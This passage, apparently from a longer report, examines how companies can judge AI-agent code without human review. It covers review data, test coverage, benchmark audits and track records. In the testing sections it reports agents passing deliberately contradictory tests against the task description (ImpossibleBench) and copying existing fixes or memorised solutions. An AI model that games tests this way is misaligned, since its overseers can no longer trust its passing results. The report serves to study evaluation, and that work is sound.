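The 31 percent could refer to a rise in the share of pull requests merged without review or in their number. If 100 of every 1,000 pull requests used to merge unreviewed, a 31 percent rise in the share would bring that to 131 of every 1,000. If the number rose by 31 percent while the total also grew, the share may have fallen. Faros's 2025 report found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more pull requests, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). If the total grew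 that much, unreviewed merges would go from 100 of 1,000 to 131 of 1,980, a drop from 10 to 6.6 percent.

Even if the share rose, this would not contradict the Harvard results. An unreviewed change has no review time, so a firm can let easy changes through unread while its average review gets longer. Chen and Stratton's data are probably the better guide to the typical firm, because they follow the same firms through adoption and the vendor did not do the analysis. Some teams could still have stopped reading changes without it showing in the average. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, which would also apply to Faros's customers.

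### Bug reports and reverts

If careless approval had become common and review had been catching many faults, bug reports should have increased. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in reports per developer, and their estimate was slightly negative. If the number of developers stayed about the same, 44 percent more code with the same number of reports would mean about 31 percent fewer per line.

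However, a bug report is only a ticket that somebody chose to file. A misaligned button and a payroll failure may each count as one report, and a fault in a feature that nobody uses may never be reported. Such unreported faults could matter here, because completed tasks rose much less than lines of code. The paper has no data on outages. One of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviewees described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for all AI-generated code. This account shows that such failures happen, but it does not show how often.

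He and colleagues found that developers later reverted a steady share of changes, even as automated review overtook human review. This is probably the best evidence here for Monperrus's position. But at a steady rate, twice as many changes means twice as many reverts, and reverts are a poor measure of maintainability. The extra output was also concentrated in newer code, so the result may not apply to old systems. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI tools make more mistakes in such systems because they can't always tell current conventions from outdated ones.

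Faros's 2025 data are less favourable. Teams with high AI adoption had 9 percent more bugs, although bugs grew far more slowly than merged pull requests. None of these sources shows that quality collapsed or that reviewers prevented a collapse.

Pull requests grew much more than finished work, which Woodruff attributes to reviewers catching faults and sending changes back. Some of the gap could instead come from padded code, abandoned work or the other human stages that Demirer and colleagues describe. To separate these explanations, a company could randomly assign similar low-risk changes to human or automated review and compare the faults in each group several months later.

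### Knowledge that a team needs to keep

Monperrus's remaining premise is that agents can perform each function of review at least as well as people. His evidence that they can find defects includes benchmark results in which agents resolve more than 80 percent of real software problems. Somebody has already reported the problems in those tasks, whereas a reviewer has to notice unreported ones. Direct measurements of automated reviewers are therefore more relevant than an agent's success at repairs. His case is much easier to accept for style and formatting, since automated tools have long handled most of that work.

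His argument about knowledge is less convincing. He points out that an agent can explain a change on demand, often in more detail than a busy colleague would. But a team learns from an explanation only if somebody reads it, and review is partly meant to make sure somebody does. Newman and colleagues found that review's value for learning has weakened but not disappeared. Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that their exchanges with code authors now felt less like mentoring, while 19 percent disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code. Forty-three percent agreed that it had become less useful for understanding the codebase, and 38 percent disagreed. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

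This knowledge matters for Monperrus's own proposal, which keeps human reviewers for risky changes. Those reviewers need to know the code, and many of them learned it by reviewing routine changes. If a team stops reading the routine changes, after a few years it may have nobody who can judge the risky ones. Monperrus acknowledges that teams could lose informal exchanges of knowledge and suggests pair programming and structured mentoring instead. These may work, but they take developers' time, which a company should subtract from the hours it saves on review.

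Reviewers also check whether the author meant to do what the code does. In the survey, 71 percent said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. This is partly because automated tools now deal with many small problems. But 56 percent said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, which may mean that authors' intentions have become harder to work out. One interviewee described finding unnecessary additions by an AI tool and asking the author "do we mean to do that?", to which the answer was often no.

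An automated reviewer that has only the written request can't settle such a question if the request doesn't cover it. Monperrus replies that design belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, and that reviewers of individual changes rarely handled it well anyway. That is reasonable for teams that discuss design before they write code, but in Newman and colleagues' survey, 44 percent said that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20 percent disagreed. On some teams, the pull request is now the first time a second person considers the design.

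### When a human reading is worth its cost

Even if every premise about faults and hours were true, it would not follow that human review should end. What matters is how many faults a person finds that the other checks have missed, and how much harm those faults would do. The expected net benefit of having a person read one change is

B = p(1 − a)hL − c

where *p* is the probability that the change contains a serious fault, *a* is the share of such faults that automated checks catch, *h* is the share of the remaining faults that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from a fault that escapes, and *c* is the cost of the reading.

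Suppose 5 percent of routine changes contain a serious fault, automated checks catch 80 percent of those faults, and a reviewer catches 20 percent of the rest. The reviewer then prevents one fault per 500 changes, or one per 250 hours of reading if each change takes half an hour. Few companies would consider that worthwhile for a hobby project or an internal report. Now suppose 10 percent of changes to the payment code contain a serious fault, the checks still catch 80 percent, and a reviewer who knows this code catches half of the rest. At an hour per change, the reviewer prevents one fault per 100 hours of reading. Charging thousands of patients twice could easily cost more than those 100 hours of work.

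The formula supports Monperrus on many routine changes, provided the automated checks work as well as assumed. It also shows why a skilled reviewer may add little. If she looks for the same faults as the automated checks, they will already have found most of what she can find, so *h* will be close to zero. Her time is better spent on what the checks have no information about, such as whether clinics want to approve each payment plan. The formula leaves out what she learns from reading the code, so a team may want people to read some routine changes even when *B* is negative.

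Reviewers can do this only if the change is readable when they receive it. Newman and colleagues asked developers which organizational and workflow measures had helped most.

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before they submit it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
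| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Pull requests must be ready before review begins | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Developers favoured better-prepared changes over additional reviewers. Reviewers naturally like measures that move work to authors, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures reduced faults. But the preference fits other problems reported in the survey, which adding a reviewer would not remove. Forty-seven percent of respondents said that at least half the time they had to review a change that was too large, and 24 percent said that authors couldn't explain or justify a change at least half the time.

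Most respondents said that AI review tools had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used the tools reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because people with long queues are more likely to turn to the tools. Nearly half of respondents also said that when they relied on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

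For the instalment feature, the manager could ask the agent to split its 4,000 lines into smaller pull requests and fix whatever the automated checks find before anyone reviews them. The manager would also need to write down what the clinics want. Someone who knows the payment system could then read the code for charges, refunds and cancellations, and leave the page layout to automated checks and a trial with clinic staff. This reviewer would need enough time to understand the payment code, and the authority to delay the release if she doesn't understand it.

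## Passing tests and test coverage

When nobody reads a code change, automated tests become the main check on it, and a manager may see only that they passed. The value of that result depends on what the tests compare the program's output with and who decided what the right output was.

### What one passing test establishes

A passing test shows that the program's output agreed with one oracle on one input. A passing test without an oracle shows even less. The Python function below splits a bill into monthly charges, in cents, and the test runs it on a bill of 100 euros.

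```python
def instalments(total_cents, months):
    return [total_cents // months] * months

def test_instalments():
    instalments(10000, 3)
```

The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, so the function returns three charges of 33.33 euros and loses a cent. The test still passes because it doesn't check the result and would fail only if the function crashed. Test coverage is 100 percent because the test runs the function's only line.

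A check that 300 euros becomes three charges of 100 euros would also pass, because 300 divides evenly by three. A check that the charges for 100 euros add up to 100 euros would fail and expose the fault. Coverage is 100 percent with any of these tests, so a coverage figure can't show which of them the company has.

### Coverage and fault detection

Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. High coverage is harder to interpret. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests, or suites, from those the programs' developers had written. They then inserted small faults into the programs and counted how many each suite caught, a method called mutation testing.

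Suites with higher coverage caught more faults. The correlation between coverage and faults caught, measured by Kendall's τ, was between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. But a suite of 1,000 tests runs more code than a suite of 10 and has more chances to catch a fault. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter forms of coverage, such as counting the branches of each decision, gave nearly the same results.

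Researchers disagree about whether to hold test suite size fixed when measuring how well coverage predicts fault detection. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue against it because developers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so small suites with high coverage and large suites with low coverage rarely occur in practice. They also describe a study of 250 Java projects in which coverage correlated strongly with the number of inserted faults the tests caught, and suite size did not improve the prediction.

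This dispute is mainly about why suites with high coverage catch more faults. For a company that uses coding agents, how the tests achieve that coverage matters more. In the study of 250 projects, the correlation was weaker for tool-generated tests than for tests written by developers. An agent that has to reach 90 percent coverage can do so with tests like the first one above, which run the code but compare nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use coverage to find code that needs more tests, not as a target.

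### The oracle problem

To catch the lost cent, a programmer has to know that the charges must add up to the bill. For much software, it is harder to say what the right output is. Researchers call this the oracle problem. If the booking company asks an agent to predict which patients will miss their appointments, nobody knows the right answer when the tests run. A request for a clearer payment page may have no single right answer. Wang and colleagues, citing Barr and others on this problem, point out that people now use coding agents for data analysis and interface design, where general criteria for passing are hard to define.

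Testers can sometimes use a rule that every right answer must satisfy. Suppose code has to split a 100-euro bill as equally as possible over three months. The rule that the charges must add up to the bill works for any amount, and testers don't have to calculate the charges first. But it would also accept charges of 100, 0 and 0 euros. A test can also be too strict. If the request allows the spare cent in any month but the tester expects it in the last, the test will fail correct code that puts it in another month.

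### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Some of the best evidence on tests that accept incorrect code comes from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking tests that the old code passed. The projects' developers wrote these tests and the agent doesn't see them, so they should be better evidence than tests an agent writes for itself.

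In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared these test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. They could accept it or request changes, giving their main reason for any request.

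Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. METR did not need to correct the test scores, because all the human changes passed the tests.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 percent of problems and the maintainers would accept its changes on 25 percent, a gap of 35 percentage points. Correcting the acceptance rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to 37 percent and reduces the gap to 23 points. METR's actual averages were similar, with a gap of 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after. Even with the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

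The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. If maintainers accept 32 of 47, the 95 percent confidence interval for their usual acceptance rate runs from about 54 to 80 percent. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. Including it would put the example's corrected gap between about 14 and 29 points.

Some maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards. Others found that a change broke other code or did not fix the original problem, even though the tests had passed. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. Most of the additional changes that passed the tests had poor code quality.

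METR also tried a looser standard, in case the maintainers had been too strict. It counted a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human changes met roughly this standard. The models' scores under it were still only about half as high as their test scores.

METR acknowledges several limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can normally revise a change after review. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the tasks were old. The corrected gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions. METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. On GitHub, where people can choose which of an agent's changes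 to submit and then have them revised, projects merge most agent-started pull requests.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, cautions that even large gaps can close quickly at the current rate of progress. The study found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the best model of each period. Part of the gap will probably remain, because tests of a program's behaviour don't measure how easy its code is to maintain.

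### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

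In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one problem asked for a repair to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one.

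The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4 percent, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had often failed. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16 percent of the 500. METR checked 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid changes on only one, but it did not choose those problems at random. If the tests reject valid changes more often than that, maintainers would have accepted some of the changes that failed, and METR's gap is somewhat too large.

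OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of problems or their solutions from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27 percent) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34 percent). A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent unsolvable.

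Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered the second flaw the main one in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. A company's own tests can have either flaw, although the rates may be very different. Developers often write tests to check one particular change, without trying to allow for every correct way to make it.

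Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty, and that 90 percent of the sound changes and half of the faulty ones pass the tests. Of the 82 changes that pass, 10 are faulty, or about 12 percent. Of the 18 that fail, 8 are sound, so a manager who treats every failure as the agent's mistake will be wrong nearly half the time.

### When the author of the code writes the tests

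The tests in these benchmarks at least came from someone other than the agent. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can misread the task and make the same mistake in both, as it did when it took "monthly" to mean every 30 days.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how faulty code affects the tests that a model writes. It gave 11 models from around the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation short programming tasks, and varied what the models could see. It counted a test as correct if a correct program passed it, and also checked whether the tests caught the fault in a faulty program for the same task. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

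| What the model saw | Tests that were correct | Faulty programs that the tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Task description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Task description only | 72% | 69% |
| Task description and the faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| The faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

Models that saw only the task description did better than models that also saw the faulty code. When GPT-4 wrote an incorrect test on one of the benchmarks, the mistake was nearly always in the expected output rather than the input, which is another instance of the oracle problem. The exception was when GPT-4 had seen only the faulty code.

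The evidence from real software is weaker. Huang and colleagues tried almost 1,000 tasks from real projects, but could use only 41 because the models rarely produced correct tests for the others. On those 41, tests based on faulty code caught 7.1 percent of the faults, compared with 13.5 percent for tests based on correct code. These figures count only cases in which every test in the set was correct. When the researchers counted individual correct tests, the rates were closer, at 31.0 and 35.3 percent.

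Faulty code also misled models less when they had written it themselves. Seeing faulty code instead of correct code reduced the accuracy of their tests by 8.5 points when the code was their own and by 17.1 points when it came from elsewhere. This suggests that models are not especially likely to miss their own mistakes. However, each model in this comparison also had a task description to check the code against. The manager at the booking company didn't define "monthly" in the request, so an agent that rereads it will find nothing that conflicts with its code.

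When nobody knows whether the code is correct, Huang and colleagues recommend giving the model that writes the tests only the task description. They also conclude that model-written tests are better at protecting mature code from new mistakes than at finding faults in new code. Tests based on working code record what the program should keep doing, but a test based on faulty code may record the fault as correct behaviour.

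### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent may also recognize that a test contradicts the request and satisfy the test anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that correct solutions fail. One version changes a single expected result, and another adds a check that contradicts an existing one. Agents are told to follow the task description, and to stop and explain if they find a flawed test, so any agent that passes has gone against the description.

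GPT-5 passed the tests for 76 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems altered to include one wrong expected result, and 54 percent of those altered to include contradictory checks. On shorter, self-contained tasks with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9 percent. Agents passed these faulty tests more often when the original version of the problem was easier.

The rate depended heavily on the agents' instructions. On the shorter tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate was 92 percent with loose instructions and 1 percent with the strictest. On the SWE-bench problems, an explicit option to hand the task to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original problems.

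Most real tasks can be completed honestly, so the 76 percent figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of passing runs are worthless. It matters most when the tests are wrong. In the example of 100 changes above, the tests might have rejected the 8 sound changes because they require the wrong behaviour. If the manager then tells the agent to keep working until every test passes, and the agent behaves as GPT-5 did, it will repair the 10 faulty changes that the tests caught but spoil about 6 of the 8 sound ones. That leaves 98 passing changes, 16 of them faulty, and raises the faulty share from 12 to 16 percent.

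Agents can pass tests by looking up the answer. According to the vendor blog Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor audited successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. In 63 percent of them, the agent had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions.

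When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If the agent had been unable to solve any of the problems it had looked up, the score would have fallen to about 32 percent, so the agent could probably solve most of them without help. Copying does less harm to the software than the behaviour in ImpossibleBench, since the copied repair may be good. But copying makes the score a poor guide to how well the agent will build a feature that nobody has built before.

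### What a manager can infer from a green run

At the booking company, some of the tests existed before the agent began work. If the agent has not changed them and they pass, the old features still behave as expected on the inputs those tests use. This is useful evidence because the tests can't be based on the agent's misreading of the new request.

The agent's new tests mainly show that the code does what the agent thinks the manager asked for. They can catch crashes and coding mistakes, but they can't show that clinics want to charge patients every 30 days. Passing tests are also weak evidence that the code is secure and maintainable.

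The manager can improve this evidence without reading all 4,000 lines. A colleague can check whether the agent edited or deleted any old tests, and whether the new ones compare their results with expected values. Someone who handles payments at a clinic can then review the inputs and expected results. They don't need to know how to program to decide whether a bill of 100 euros should be split into charges of 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 euros. Held-out tests and mutation testing can provide stronger evidence, but they take more work to set up.

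If a test fails, somebody should check that the test is correct before telling the agent to make it pass. The manager can also tell the agent to stop and report any test that seems to contradict the request. The coverage report's list of lines that no test runs is more useful than its percentage. With 95 percent coverage, the remaining 5 percent could be the code that handles refunds, and passing every test would be no evidence that refunds work.

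## Reputation and track record

The manager at the booking company could judge the instalment feature by the record of the agent that wrote it, instead of examining the feature itself. People rely on reputation when they use something they can't inspect. It lets them predict the quality of new work from past work, and it gives the producer something to lose by being careless.

A good track record and a strong incentive to be careful don't always go together. A contractor about to retire may have an excellent record but little to lose from doing poor work, while a new firm that has put its savings into its first contract has no record but a strong reason to be careful.

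### Another team's code

Willison no longer reads every line his coding agent writes, even for software in production, and he explains this by comparing the agent to another team. When he managed engineers at larger organizations, another team might hand over a service for resizing images. He would read its documentation, resize some images and start building on it. He would look at the team's code only if the service seemed to have bugs or ran slowly.

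He is starting to treat agents the same way, but it makes him uncomfortable. Unlike a team, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has no professional reputation to protect and can't be accountable for what it does. Still, he says it keeps getting straightforward work right.

How much this matters depends on how strongly reputation influenced the team. Suppose a team can save 5 hours by skipping a check, but would lose goodwill worth 100 hours of work if users traced a resulting fault back to the team. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected loss is 10 hours and the check is worthwhile. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is only 2 hours, which is less than the check takes. Concern for its reputation therefore gives even a human team little reason to prevent faults that users are unlikely to notice or trace.

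The people behind an agent have something to lose. Anthropic would lose sales if Claude Code often produced faulty software, although one wrong charge at one dental clinic would hardly affect the company. The person who submits the agent's change can lose her colleagues' trust or her job if it is faulty. She therefore has a reason to check the code, but she may lack the time or skill.

Anthropic does not rely on the agent's record alone. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Boris Cherny, who argues that production code written by Claude should be held to a higher standard than code written by a person. Cherny says the company's safeguards include extensive tests, automated security reviews and daily runs of fuzzers, which are programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail.

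The comparison is also imperfect because the two records cover different things. If other teams have used the image service for months, they have probably already run into many of its faults. An agent writes new code for each request, so its record covers only its earlier code, and nobody has yet used the new code.

### When a record transfers

Engineers who work on safety-critical systems face a similar question when they want to reuse software that has run without failure elsewhere. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that the software's past reliability predicts its future reliability only if the inputs occur with exactly the same frequencies as before. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the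 old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its clean record.

A track record can also depend on conditions that nobody noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

A coding agent's record likewise applies only to a particular model, with particular instructions and tools, on particular kinds of task. A newer model may be better on average but worse at something a company needs. In METR's study, Claude 4 Opus got better test results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fared hardly any better in maintainers' reviews. Before relying on the old record, a company can test the new model on some of the company's own past tasks.

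Instructions can matter as much as the model, as they did for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench's faulty tests. New tools can also make an old mistake more harmful. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong records does little harm in a private copy of the database but could do a lot if it gains access to the live one.

The type of task probably causes the most trouble, because most track records consist mainly of routine work. Willison's example of a task that Claude Code will get right is a small piece of a web service that looks up data and returns it in a standard format, which programmers have written a great many times. The instalment feature depends on how dental clinics handle cancelled treatment, which the agent may never have encountered.

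Suppose an agent fails on 0.1 percent of routine tasks and 30 percent of unusual ones, and 3 of every 100 tasks it gets are unusual. Its overall failure rate is about 1 percent, but nine in ten of its failures occur on unusual tasks. A manager who knows only the overall rate would badly underestimate the risk of giving it an unusual task. Separate records for each kind of work would reveal the difference, but a useful record for the rare kinds would take a long time to build.

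### Normalization of deviance

A run of successes can also change what people consider safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Those flights had returned safely, so engineers and managers gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the ones before it, and she did not blame the disaster on reckless managers breaking the rules.

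Willison sees some of this in his own work. Each time a model writes correct code without close supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it later when he shouldn't.

It is reasonable to trust an agent more after it has done well, but past success can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, shuttle engineers and managers took reassurance from earlier flights with damaged seals, when the damage was a warning. They also applied their experience to a launch in much colder weather than any before it, even though cold stiffens rubber seals.

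A software team can misjudge an agent's track record in two ways. If a colleague catches the agent's wrong refund calculation before release, the company's records may show only that the corrected change merged successfully, even though the agent's original work should count as a failure. The team might also stop reading changes to page layouts, then changes to internal reports, and finally changes to payment code, each time relying on the agent's record with easier work.

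An agent's track record becomes less reliable as its reviewers check less of its work. A team that reads less code finds fewer faults in it, so the agent's record can improve just because the team is checking less.

### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect record leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record of that length doesn't exclude at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

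p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean uses. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's tables.

The formula also depends on several assumptions that an agent's record can easily violate. The table shows how much these violations can weaken the evidence from 300 apparently clean changes.

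| Assumption | How it might fail | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | – | 1% |
| Every failure is noticed | Users notice only half of them | 2% |
| The failure rate stays constant | The company switched models after 200 changes, so only the last 100 count | 3% |
| Uses are independent | The changes came in 30 batches of ten near-copies that succeed or fail together | 10% |
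| Future tasks resemble past ones | The next task is unusual, and only 9 of the 300 were | 28% |

Ladkin and Littlewood also require software to respond to the same input in the same way, whatever happened before. Coding agents don't meet this condition. The formula can still work for them if the company's tasks behave like independent draws with a fixed chance of failure, but someone would have to show that they do.

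Some software needs a failure rate far too low to demonstrate in this way. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system such as an aircraft's flight control, with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and a good estimate needs more than one.

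Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones become harder to find. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 per input as testers removed its faults. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years.

These figures assume that the system handles ten inputs a second and that testing runs no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers could measure very high reliability in a system that rarely receives an input, if they could test each input quickly. Ashmore likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

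The booking company's needs are much more modest. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 instalment charges is wrong, it needs about 30,000 correct charges in a row. A computer can simulate that many quickly, as long as the simulated bills resemble real ones and the company has an oracle to check the charges. But the result would apply only to this version of the feature, so the company would need new evidence for the next feature the agent writes.

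### What weeks of use reveal

Willison's preferred sign of quality, that somebody has used the software for weeks, is evidence about the product itself. If a fault affects a share *q* of uses, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If someone uses a program ten times a day for two weeks (140 uses), a fault that affects 5 percent of uses will almost certainly appear. A fault that affects 1 percent of uses has a 76 percent chance of appearing, and one that affects 0.1 percent has a 13 percent chance.

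Two weeks of personal use will expose most of the common faults but miss many rare ones. It may also miss faults that are common for other people. For example, someone who tests booking software at a clinic where no patient cancels will not learn whether it handles refunds correctly.

More users provide stronger evidence. In 2026, the developer Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The rewrite added more than a million lines of code. Willison reports that Claude Code used the new version for nearly a month, and Sumner wrote that apart from a faster start on Linux, "barely anyone noticed". Users would probably have noticed a serious fault in anything Claude Code does often. However, Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. The rewrite also had a test suite with a million checks, so the evidence of its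 success did not come from use alone.

Ordinary use is much less likely to reveal security holes than other bugs, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never enter. In September 2026, after somebody reported security problems in Willison's database-publishing tool, Datasette, he and a colleague audited it with three AI models. The audit helped them find what he calls "some very subtle bugs", and they released fixes for the stable version and the newer test version, both of which people were already using.

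A few weeks of use also reveal little about maintenance costs. Willison quotes the programmer James Shore, who points out that if a team doubles its output and each piece of code costs as much to maintain as before, its maintenance costs double. If each piece costs twice as much to maintain, the total quadruples. The team may not notice until it has to change the code.

### How open-source projects have responded

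Open-source projects often have to judge work from strangers, and they used to rely largely on track record. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, explains that people earned a project's trust by doing work, taking responsibility for it and staying around. The effort that went into a large change was also a reasonable sign of good faith. AI tools have removed that effort, so Ladybird, an open-source web browser, stopped accepting public pull requests in June 2026 and closed those already open.

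Kling also worried about security, since a browser handles untrusted material from the whole internet. He notes that attackers have already spent long periods earning open-source maintainers' trust in order to abuse it. A good record offers little protection against someone who builds it for that purpose and is willing to lose it, and AI makes such a record easier to build.

Other projects still accept code from outsiders but screen the people first. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires first-time contributors to describe in their own words what they want to change and why. If a maintainer vouches for them, they can submit pull requests. Otherwise, the project closes their pull requests automatically. Contributors may use AI to write code, but they must be able to explain it without AI.

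Ghostty also keeps a public list of people who repeatedly break its rules or submit poor work. It blocks them, and other projects can use the list to do the same. This gives contributors something to lose. Someone on the list could open a new account, but would then need a maintainer to vouch for it. The weak point is the request to be vouched for, because an agent can write one that sounds personal.

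In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to established collaborators. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a later feature that caps how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Pull requests opened by an outsider's AI agent count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. A contributor with ten possible changes and room for three has a reason to choose the best ones, so the cap partly restores a deterrent to submitting poor work.

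The effect depends on where a project sets the cap. The coding tool Kilo Code asks people to keep to three, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). The mapping software project GRASS chose 20 to avoid bothering existing collaborators, as Choinière (2026) explains in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*. Neither limit stops someone who sends one poor change to each of several hundred projects, a problem GitHub says it is still exploring.

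GitHub also plans to let projects exempt contributors automatically, based on signs such as account age or a previously merged pull request. This would save maintainers work, but people could game it by waiting for an account to age or by correcting a spelling mistake to get a first change merged.

Some projects have concluded that they need little outside code. Treude and Baltes report that OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex, accepts no outside code because Codex makes the code comparatively easy to write. tldraw's *Stay away from my trash* asks why a project would want other people to write its code if that is the easy part. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI may not be the only reason projects stop accepting outside code. Ladybird, for example, also wanted a tighter process as it prepared to release a browser to the public.

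Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about alternatives to ordinary pull requests. Restricting access was the response that projects most often reported adopting. The documents are not a representative sample of projects, and none includes a test of whether restrictions improve review.

### The cost to newcomers

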